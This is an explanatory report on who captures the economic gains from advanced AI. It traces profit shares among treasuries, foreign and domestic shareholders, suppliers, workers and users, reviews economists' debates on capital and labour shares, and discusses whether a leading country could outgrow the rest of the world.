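# Who gets the economic gains from advanced AI, and how a treaty could fix the shares

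## Who can receive the gains from advanced AI, and by what routes?

Advanced AI means AI able to do most economically valuable work. OpenAI's charter similarly defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems could produce far more than people produce now. The extra goods and income could go mostly to the firms that build the systems, or to the citizens and treasury of the country where those firms are based, or they could spread across the rest of the world.

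Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed ways to settle early how the gains will be divided, through taxes, public funds, binding promises by firms, and treaties. Most of them assume that the United States will be the leading country, meaning the one whose firms or government are ahead in developing advanced AI. Accounting for the gains would work much the same way if China or another country led. That accounting has to come first, because people who argue about "the gains" often count different things as gains.

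### Recipients and routes

Users gain through lower prices. Someone who would have paid $50 a month for an AI assistant but pays $20 is better off by $30 a month. Economists call that difference consumer surplus. Users don't receive it as money, and governments don't tax it, but it reaches a user in Nairobi as readily as one in Ohio if the firm sells in both places.

Workers gain through higher wages if AI raises demand for their work, and lose wages if it replaces them. Staff at AI firms often own shares too, so they can gain as both workers and owners.

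Suppliers of chips, data centres and energy are paid before any profit is calculated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic filing that put the company's future leases of computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in fiscal 2026, for cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue, according to CentrumXP's Polish article on Microsoft's accounts, *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*.

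These are revenues, and a supplier gains only what remains after its own costs. Google has to build data centres and pay for power. Its suppliers have costs too, and some of them, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, are foreign. So part of what an American user pays for AI goes abroad as a business expense and never becomes AI profit in the United States.

A plan to share out AI developers' profits could miss gains that go to their suppliers. Zuckerman notes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to turn a profit while taking in tens of billions in revenue. A law that gave the public half of a developer's profit would yield nothing in a year when the developer made a loss, even if its suppliers made record profits.

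Shareholders, at home and abroad, receive the remaining profit through dividends, share buybacks or a higher share price. The leading country's treasury collects taxes on profits, wages and dividends, and can also own shares. During Donald Trump's second term, the US government has taken significant holdings in Intel, GlobalFoundries and US Steel, and in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent levy on AI companies, payable in shares. Zuckerman describes both the holdings and the proposal, along with Norway's oil-funded public wealth fund, which holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen.

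Other governments have weaker versions of the same tools. They can tax AI business within their jurisdiction, and their state funds can buy shares. They can also receive transfers, which are payments not earned by selling or owning anything. Transfers can go from a treasury to households, from one government to another, or from a foundation to a cause. Unlike a wage or a dividend, a transfer happens only if someone with the money chooses to give it or has already committed to doing so.

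### Output, national income and the typical citizen

A country's gains from advanced AI can be large on one economic measure and small on another. Gross domestic product, or output, is the value of what people and machines produce inside the country, whoever owns the machines. National income is what residents earn, which equals output plus the income they receive from abroad minus the income that goes to foreigners. Median income, which half of citizens exceed, measures what the typical citizen earns.

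Suppose a country has ten households earning 50 each. An AI firm sets up there and produces an extra 500, half of which goes to foreign shareholders and half to one local household. Output doubles from 500 to 1,000 and national income rises by half to 750, but the median household still earns 50.

Ireland shows that the first gap can be large. In 2015 its measured output jumped by about a quarter, mainly because multinational companies moved intellectual property and other assets there on paper. Irish living standards did not rise to match, and the country's statisticians later introduced a separate income measure that removes much of the effect. The gap can also run the other way. Norwegians own shares in companies around the world through their sovereign wealth fund, so profits made abroad can raise Norway's national income.

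None of the three measures includes consumer surplus. If advanced AI made medical advice nearly free, recorded output could fall while people became much better off.

### Following 100 of profit

Suppose a US AI firm earns $100 in profit and pays the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent. The Treasury gets $21, and $79 remains for shareholders.

Foreigners held 18.3 percent of US equities at the end of June 2025, or $19.9 trillion out of $108.6 trillion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026). If they own the same share of the AI firm, 14.5 of the 79 in profit belongs to them and 64.5 to Americans. The foreign share has grown from 11 percent in 2008, when 8.7 of the same profit would have gone abroad.

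The American part then divides very unevenly. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which estimate who holds each kind of household wealth, have in recent years put roughly 87 percent of corporate shares and mutual funds with the richest tenth of households and about 1 percent with the poorest half. Applied to the 64.5, those proportions complete the split:

| Recipient | Out of 100 in profit |
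|---|---|
| US federal treasury | 21 |
| Foreign shareholders | 14.5 |
| Richest tenth of US households | about 56 |
| Next four-tenths | about 8 |
| Poorest half | under 1 |

Ownership of US public shares is also highly concentrated as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and 1 when one person holds everything. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, puts it at well over 0.9. Even a Gini of 0.9 implies that the tenth of people with the most shares own at least three-quarters of the total. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans held no shares.

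The firm adds 100 to output and 85.5 to national income, but households in the poorer half get almost nothing as shareholders. If the government spent the treasury's 21 evenly across households, the poorer half would get 10.5, about sixteen times what it gets from shares.

The rest of the world also divides its 14.5 unevenly. Foreigners hold $35.3 trillion in US securities of all kinds, of which emerging economies hold $4.7 trillion, around 13 percent. If they held the same proportion of foreign-owned shares, they would get about 2 of the 100. The true figure is probably lower, because the US Treasury finds that their holdings are mostly safer assets held by governments and central banks, while investors in rich countries dominate the riskier ones.

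The example is rough. Tax credits can push a firm's real rate below 21 percent, and shareholders pay further tax on dividends. The split treats every American-held share as if a household owned it directly, but pension funds and endowments hold many of them, and pensions are spread more widely than brokerage accounts. The foreign figure is based on where the holder resides, so an American's money in a Cayman Islands fund counts as foreign. It also leaves out direct investment, meaning foreign stakes large enough to carry real influence over a company. Official statistics count income from small foreign stakes only when the firm pays a dividend, so if the firm kept its profits, measured US national income would be higher than 85.5. None of this is likely to change the conclusion that most of the profit goes to well-off Americans.

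AI firms may also differ from the market average in who owns them. Many of the fastest-growing ones have been private, and Trammell argues that ownership of private firms is even more concentrated than that of listed firms, because only founders, early staff and large investors can own shares directly. He puts private firms' share of US corporate capital at 19 percent, up from 8 percent in 2000. Small investors can still own part of a private firm indirectly, by holding shares in a listed company that has invested in it. This indirect route has mattered a good deal for the two best-known AI developers.

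### Who owns the leading AI firms

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6 percent at the listing and Google 13.4 percent, both without voting rights. At the offer price, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC and several other chip companies bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Amazon and Google also rent computing to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell their own models that compete with Claude. Sales through the big cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A cloud company with these ties can gain from Anthropic's success even in years when Anthropic makes no profit.

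OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a foundation still controls it. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the split after the company's October 2025 reorganisation: 26 percent for the OpenAI Foundation, roughly 27 percent for Microsoft, and 47 percent for current and former employees and other investors. The foundation also has a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft's stake was still 27 percent in its fiscal 2026 report, according to CentrumXP. But OpenAI has raised more money since the reorganisation, so the other holdings may have changed.

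The OpenAI Foundation's quarter stake in OpenAI may become a large gain for the public, but so far the gain is mostly on paper. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it held. The foundation cannot easily spend shares it has not sold, and one early year proves little about the next twenty. Still, a foundation can hold wealth for the public's benefit without handing much of it over.

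Alphabet, Google's parent company, has had public shareholders since 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of a class of shares with ten votes each, so they have just over half the votes but a much smaller part of the equity. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has no class of shares with extra votes. As of 2025, its co-founder Jensen Huang owned just under 4 percent, and its largest shareholders were Vanguard and BlackRock, which manage money for millions of savers.

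Foreign states can also gain by buying stakes in AI companies. Trammell points out that the sultan of Oman could invest in Elon Musk's xAI when it was a private company, while an American could not do so through a retirement account. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and Qatar's sovereign fund both bought into Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Buying a stake is probably the simplest way for a small rich country to get a share of AI profits, since only the seller has to agree, but a poor country without a fund cannot do this.

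### What "fixing a share" can mean

To fix a share is to set a proportion in advance, by law, contract or treaty. The advantage of a proportion over a sum of money is that the parties can agree on it without knowing how big the gains will be. But they also have to specify what it is a proportion of, because a tenth of one thing can be worth many times a tenth of another, as the example of the firm with 100 in profit shows.

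A tenth of its pre-tax *profit* is 10. This amount depends on who defines profit. A firm has less profit to share if it pays its suppliers more or books its earnings in an affiliate abroad.

A tenth of its *equity* is a claim on 7.9, because the firm pays tax before shareholders receive anything, and the firm may choose to pay out none of it. But shares have a price today if investors expect profits later, so a stake in a company with heavy losses can be worth $147 billion. A shareholder's percentage can also shrink when the company issues new shares. Amazon holds notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6 percent if it converted them all into shares. Someone who held exactly 10 percent of the company and sold nothing would then have about 9 percent.

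*Taxing rights* let a country tax a share of a firm's profit, but the country collects only its tax rate times that share. A country with the right to tax a tenth of the firm's profit collects 2.1 percent of the total profit if it uses the American rate of 21 percent, and nothing if it sets its rate at zero.

*Votes* bring in no money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out share classes that separate votes from profit unusually cleanly. A company organised by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, carry full economic rights and almost no votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a third class that elects a majority of the board and has no claim on profit.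 A government that negotiated for "a share of Anthropic" could therefore end up with only income or only votes, depending on the class.

The last kind is a share of *physical resources*: chips, data-centre capacity or electricity. AI firms already make deals in these units. In the announcement that GIC carries, Anthropic lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. A tenth of that total would be up to one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Firms can't reduce this kind of share by redefining profit, but its holder needs models worth running on the capacity and has to replace the chips every few years as they age.

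## Within the leading country, would the gains go to owners, workers or users?

The example of the AI firm followed a given profit of 100 to its owners, but most national income still goes to workers as pay. Economists call the part that goes to owners of assets the capital share, and the part that goes to workers the labour share. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts the capital share in US private business at 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. If advanced AI pushed it close to 100 percent, almost everyone's income would depend on what they own, and many Americans own no company shares. Whether that happens depends mostly on how easily machines can replace people.

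### Why more capital can mean less for its owners

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage by which firms increase the number of machines per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of using machines. If σ is below one, capital and labour are gross complements. Firms need people to run the machines, so adding machines makes people more valuable. If σ is above one, they are gross substitutes, and firms can keep adding machines without needing many more people.

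The standard production function with a constant σ is

Y = [(BK)^ρ + (AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K and L are the amounts of capital and labour, and B and A measure how productive each is. If each unit of capital and labour earns what one more unit would add to output, then capital income divided by labour income equals (BK/AL)^ρ. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and doubling capital halves that ratio. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and doubling capital raises the ratio by about 40 percent.

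In a hypothetical economy that produces 90, owners get 30 and workers get 60. Capital then grows while the workforce and technology stay the same.

| | Output | Owners get | Workers get | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| σ = 0.5, capital × 4 | 120 | 13 | 107 | 11% |
| σ = 0.5, capital × 100 | 134 | 0.7 | 134 | 0.5% |
| σ = 2, capital × 4 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
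| σ = 2, capital × 100 | 1,440 | 1,200 | 240 | 83% |

If capital and labour are complements, owners as a group earn less after their capital quadruples than they did before. Each owner still has a reason to invest, but their combined investment lowers the return. If capital and labour are substitutes, capital's share of income keeps rising towards 100%.

Workers in the last row get only a sixth of output, yet they earn 240, more than in any other row. Wages therefore don't have to fall when labour's share of output does. The example holds technology fixed, so it leaves out the risk that workers lose pay when firms hand their tasks to machines, even while output grows.

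### Trammell and Patel on Piketty

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. The rich save more of their income. They also earn higher returns because they can pay for better managers and choose from more kinds of investment.

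Trammell, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025, accepts both points, but he and Patel disagree with Piketty about what happened next. Concentrated wealth makes incomes ever more unequal only if the capital share stays high as the rich accumulate capital, which requires capital and labour to be substitutes. Trammell and Patel think capital and labour have been complements. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so past saving by the rich lowered returns on capital and raised wages.

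A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that, at least for the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. Consistent with this, among countries at the technological frontier, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. The richest economies have also grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. If machines had been able to replace people all along, they could have built more machines without waiting for workers, and growth should have accelerated as technology improved.

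Piketty's evidence that capital substitutes for labor comes from mid-20th-century Britain and France. Capital was scarce there and its share of income fell, whereas the share would have been expected to rise if capital and labor were complements. Trammell and Patel answer that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found the opposite pattern after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and prices. Two countries in one unusual period are weak evidence against the wider record, so Trammell and Patel are probably right that capital and labor were complements in the past.

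They expect full automation to reverse the relationship. Full automation here means that capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for high pay, but production would not depend on their work. Robots would stay useful as their number grew, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%.

Income would then become at least as unequal as wealth. The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect even more inequality, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, usually their own homes, which don't help make chips or robots. Company shares would gain much more, and their ownership is far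 more concentrated than that of wealth in general. As an illustration, they suggest that the income Gini might settle at 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

In practice people save at different rates, and high returns magnify the resulting gap in wealth. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that return 20 percent a year. One reinvests 90 percent of the return and the other 80 percent, so their fortunes grow by 18 and 16 percent a year. After a century the first family is about 5.5 times as rich as the second. At a return of 5 percent, the same habits would leave it only 1.6 times as rich.

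Private firms could widen the gap further. They now hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, and Trammell and Patel link the growth in that share to the rising value of technology that outsiders find hard to assess. Small investors can't check such a firm's prospects, and the firm may lose its advantage if it publishes the details, so it raises money from a few large investors who can inspect the firm. AI might reverse this by making firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool. But it might also end the turnover among the rich that new founders bring, once AI systems controlled by existing owners take over the role of entrepreneur.

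In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that computers can do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. A worker's wage then can't exceed the price of the computing power needed to do the same work. Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AI reached this level, but stop growing with the economy. Labour's share of income falls to zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. This result depends on the assumption of full automation, and it mostly concerns relative incomes.

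On his figures, that limit could also be far off. He puts the economy's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even on the lowest estimate for the brain, four billion workers have about 40,000 times the capacity of all today's computers. If copying a worker's output takes as much computing as a brain does, machine capacity would have to reach about a hundred times the human total before the labour share had to fall to 1 percent. That point would come sooner if AI systems need much less computing than a brain for many jobs, as they may.

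### The bottleneck argument

AI could do a great deal of work and still leave workers with most of the income, if some essential work still needs people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. When one step becomes nearly free, the steps that still need people limit how much anyone can produce, and buyers spend a larger share of their money on those steps. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Computers, for example, are everywhere, but their prices have fallen so fast that the sector still makes up less than 5 percent of US value added.

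Jones and Tonetti calculate the limit by treating production as a set of tasks that complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 between tasks, although a machine can fully replace a person within any one task. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The gain is under 2 percent for software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, and less than a fifth for cognitive work worth a third of GDP. Since the automated tasks now cost nothing, all the income goes to whoever does the remaining tasks.

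Their model also explains why the capital share has moved so little. Each newly automated task moves income from workers to owners, but improving the machines that do already automated tasks makes those tasks cheaper and moves income back to workers. In their calibration, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, while the capital share rose only from 35 to 42 percent. The task figures are shaky because Jones and Tonetti derived them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated, which they call a "heroic measurement".

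In the model, the long-run capital share depends on the last few tasks left to humans. If 3 percent of tasks always require humans, the capital share eventually falls to zero. If machines become able to do every task within a finite time, it reaches 100 percent. If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the capital share stays near 36 percent. So the disagreement with Trammell and Patel is mainly about whether any essential human work will remain, rather than whether capital and labour are complements today.

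There is a strong economic reason to doubt that it will. If a few human tasks were bottlenecks for the whole economy, wages for them would be enormous, and so would the reward for automating them. Trammell and Patel argue that if a replacement can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make that price worth paying. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where machines improve as they collect data. In that model, even when tasks are complementary, automation spreads quickly enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income approaches 100%.

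Jones and Tonetti suggest that lasting human work could include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Some people may also want a human therapist or athlete however good the machine is. Restrepo replies that an AI therapist with vast computing power, available at any hour, would make up for the missing human touch. His result depends on this guess about people's tastes. If people spent a growing part of their income on human company for its own sake, the labour share wouldn't have to vanish.

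New kinds of work could have the same effect. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the simulated labour share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40 percent if no new human tasks appear, or about 60 percent if new tasks balance the automated ones. The model assumes that people are as productive in the new tasks as machines are in the automated ones. That may hold for a time, but it would be hard to sustain if AI could do most new work as soon as it appeared.

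### Competition between AI firms

Users could capture much of the value whatever happens to wages. Running a model costs much less than training it, so a firm whose rival sells an equally good model can win customers by cutting its price. If the rival does the same, the price falls towards the cost of running the models.

William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in US non-farm business kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. When a firm cuts its costs and rivals can't yet copy it, its price falls by less than its costs, and the difference becomes extra profit. Nordhaus estimated from the relationship between profits and productivity growth that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the savings, and that this extra profit shrank by a fifth each year. An innovation that saved the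 economy 100 a year would earn its innovator 7 in the first year and less than 1 by the tenth, when the economy would still be saving 100 a year.

The 2.2 percent figure is an average over a whole economy, and a few firms with few rivals could do much better. If AI were worth $20 trillion a year to Americans, even 2.2 percent would be $440 billion.

Users also get most of the value from today's chatbots, according to estimates. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen payment of between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that is $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The estimate for July 2026 is $183 billion, according to the Stanford page that tracks it, *What is generative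 AI worth?* (Nguyen). It rose after March because more people used AI, although the average valuation fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare these sums with the approximately $14.2 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft together earned from consumers worldwide in 2025. On those figures, American users got at least 89 percent of the combined total that year. Collis had earlier estimated users' share at about 93 percent for 2024.

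The survey measures how much money people would demand to give up AI. This is usually more than they would pay to get it, so consumer surplus as usually defined is probably lower than the survey's estimate. But 12 percent of respondents refused even $500, and the estimate leaves out any value above that amount. Half of users would have accepted about $11, so a minority accounts for most of the value. Income was only weakly related to how much someone valued the tools, so this gain is spread very differently from share ownership.

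A bigger problem is that present prices may not last. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka suggest in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) that AI firms are charging little now to grow quickly. If so, part of what users gain is a subsidy from investors who expect to get it back. The revenue comparison also leaves out business customers, who may pass lower costs on to their own customers or keep the savings as profit.

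Whether AI firms can raise prices later depends on how good the alternatives are. Many users could probably switch, since respondents used 2.6 AI products on average and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, adds that cheaper computing and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier for new firms to compete. But these firms still need chips and cloud capacity, and a large cloud company can reserve scarce processors for itself and build its own model into software that its customers already use.

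Even perfect competition would not ensure that the gains go to users. It removes the profit a firm makes above its costs, but those costs include a normal return to the owners of chips, buildings and power plants. In an economy without human labour, every cost would be a payment to owners of capital or natural resources. The capital share could therefore reach 100 percent even if no AI developer made any profit above its costs. Restrepo's model, in which all income eventually goes to computing, assumes perfect competition. Nordhaus's estimate is about innovators, so it can be right for AI developers even if Trammell and Patel are right about owners in general.

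Cheaper goods would still help people with modest incomes. If a worker's pay stayed at $50,000 while prices fell by half, the worker could buy twice as much. Someone with no income or assets would gain only from free goods.

### Redistribution as automation increases

Growiec and colleagues compare ways of spreading the gains at different stages of automation, using a model that separates physical capital, including chips and robots, from AI software. While some essential tasks still require people, AI software's share of income rises at first and then falls back, and inequality returns towards its earlier level. Once AI can do all essential tasks, physical capital becomes the bottleneck because it can't be copied as easily as software. Its share of income then approaches 100%, while the shares of labour and AI software approach zero.

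This matters for what a government should tax. In the short run, a "token tax" on the use of AI models could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because so few people own the leading AI systems. But in the long run, its revenue would shrink toward zero as a share of national income. A tax on all capital would keep its base, and so would universal basic capital, which gives every citizen an ownership stake in capital that they cannot sell.

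If a government taxes all income at one flat rate and returns the money in equal payments to everyone, the Gini coefficient falls by a percentage equal to the tax rate. Lowering it from 0.75 to today's 0.42 would take a rate of 44 percent, and lowering it from 0.95 would take 56 percent. Those rates are not far above what some rich countries collect from high earners now, but the calculation assumes that nobody saves less or moves assets abroad. Trammell and Patel expect capital to move abroad more easily under full automation, because a robot factory could operate almost anywhere. They also think a given fall in saving would do more damage than it does today, because growth would then depend on saving.

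The payments also have to grow with the economy. A basic income fixed in dollars would become trivial in an economy that doubled every few years, so Growiec and colleagues recommend tying it to capital income. They warn that owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. Universal basic capital grows with the economy automatically, and people may defend an asset they already own more readily than a payment the legislature sets each year.

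### Current evidence, and what would change the picture

Evidence on whether AI is reducing employment is mixed. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) report a Stanford finding that the number of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. But they also cite a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh that found hiring for such jobs had begun to weaken in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. In a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* survey described in the Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, prominent economists split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment.

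Studies of particular jobs show clear effects, some positive and some negative. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents that Marciniak reviews, agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour with AI help, and the less experienced gained the most. In another study, freelancers whose work resembled what text and image generators produce lost both jobs and earnings. Neither result shows how much of the extra output firms will eventually pay out in wages. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, though AI is improving unusually fast.

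The capital share of 42 percent in 2023 is high by American standards, but most of the data behind it come from before firms used generative AI widely. The best-known developers have struggled to make a profit, and prices have fallen. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, dropped from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This fits the competition argument, but better chips and smaller models would have lowered costs even without much rivalry. The gap between what leading firms charge and what it costs them to run their models would be more informative, once they are no longer cutting prices to win customers. If that gap stayed small, it would suggest that users were keeping most of the value, but if it widened while rivals disappeared, it would mean that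 developers were taking more.

The best evidence for the bottleneck argument would be rapid wage growth in work that AI can't do, such as nursing care or electrical repair, together with a falling share of spending on what AI does well. Trammell and Patel's view would gain support if the capital share kept rising as firms added capital much faster than workers, and returns on that capital did not fall much.

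Growth figures will be less useful. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two calibrations, where machines improve at their historical pace, economic growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not people are eventually needed. In the faster one, where the whole economy automates like the computer industry, full automation makes incomes explode before 2060.

A more direct test is whether capital can reproduce itself without human labour. Trammell discusses how to measure this in an interview with the research group Forethought. Building a data centre today takes electricians, chip engineers and people who make turbines. If the hours of human work needed for each new gigawatt of capacity kept falling towards zero, the labour share could collapse even while wages in the remaining jobs rose.

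## Would the leading country keep the gains, or would they spread abroad?

If machines could build more machines without human labour, a country's growth would no longer depend on how many workers it had. The first country to reach that point could keep reinvesting its output in more AI and robots, and perhaps pull further ahead every year. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. That would give it a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Davidson, who calls the piece speculative, tentatively concludes that the leader probably could reach that share, but only if it worked hard to stop other countries from copying its technology.

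### When bigger economies grow faster

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do both cognitive and physical work, because countries could then turn output into extra labour. He represents this with the equation

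Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose k is 0.01, t is in years, and two countries start with outputs of 1 and 0.5.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio if both grew exponentially at one rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
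| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 2 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 | 2 |

The leader grows 1 percent a year at first and 10 percent at year 90, when the follower still grows less than 1 percent. The leader's output becomes infinite in year 100, so the equation can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

The result holds only if each country's growth depends on its own output alone. If growth depended on the size of the world economy, because ideas and goods crossed borders freely, both countries would speed up together and the ratio would stay at 2. Growth also has to become very fast, with output doubling every couple of years, before one country can produce nearly everything. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

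### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade grow partly by using each other's output, so the equation applies better to trading blocs than to single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with the United States, their combined output would start at 3 times that of the United States and reach 21 times after 30 years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else on its own.

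Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would put the US share at about 70 percent. The US share is already about a quarter, so it can't grow eightfold, but if US output rose from one-third of everyone else's to eight-thirds, its share would be 73 percent. Britain is only one case, though, and the United States overtook it in total output before the end of the nineteenth century.

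A leader that stopped trading would also lose its foreign suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, so the leader still has more than half of the total. If its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

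The example assumes that everyone loses equally. A country that relied heavily on advanced chips could lose more than its rivals if it was cut off from ASML and TSMC, and those companies could supply the runner-up instead. That would give the companies a strong position in any negotiation.

### Copying

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy. Countries behind the technological frontier can adopt what already works instead of having to discover it themselves. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, made similar systems easier to build. Customers abroad can also train their own models on the answers they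 buy, and take apart any robot or chip they get hold of.

American firms would also want to sell abroad. AI that does cognitive work is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the United States richer.

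Davidson describes two ways this could happen. A small group might seize power, use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, and put dominance ahead of prosperity. Or the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, might try to outgrow authoritarian countries together. The second seems more likely because it would extend an existing policy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

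A bloc that left the rest of the world behind would set a precedent its own members might fear. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can trade among themselves and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He doubts that this fear would stop a bloc whose members shared an ideology, because no later faction would have a similar cause to unite around. That seems optimistic about the bloc's unity, since allied democracies often quarrel over trade. He argues more convincingly that if a single country outgrew the world, its government could stop any part of its economy from splitting off.

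### Could a leader do it more easily?

Some critics think Davidson overrates copying. People need months or years to reverse-engineer a product and build their own version. If the leader were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, it would make 50 years of progress in six months, and the copy would be obsolete before it reached the market. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would replace the researchers who now know the secrets. If a company like ASML refused to cooperate, an AI developer with enough money could hire its staff, pay its suppliers to switch sides or buy it outright. On this view, even a small country with a lead of several months could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

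The strength of this argument depends on which AI the followers can use. German engineers working without AI would fall too far behind to catch up. With AI almost as good as the leader's, they could copy inventions faster as the leader produced them faster. Competing American firms would probably sell them such AI, but a single firm that developed both the AI and the new products would have good reason to refuse.

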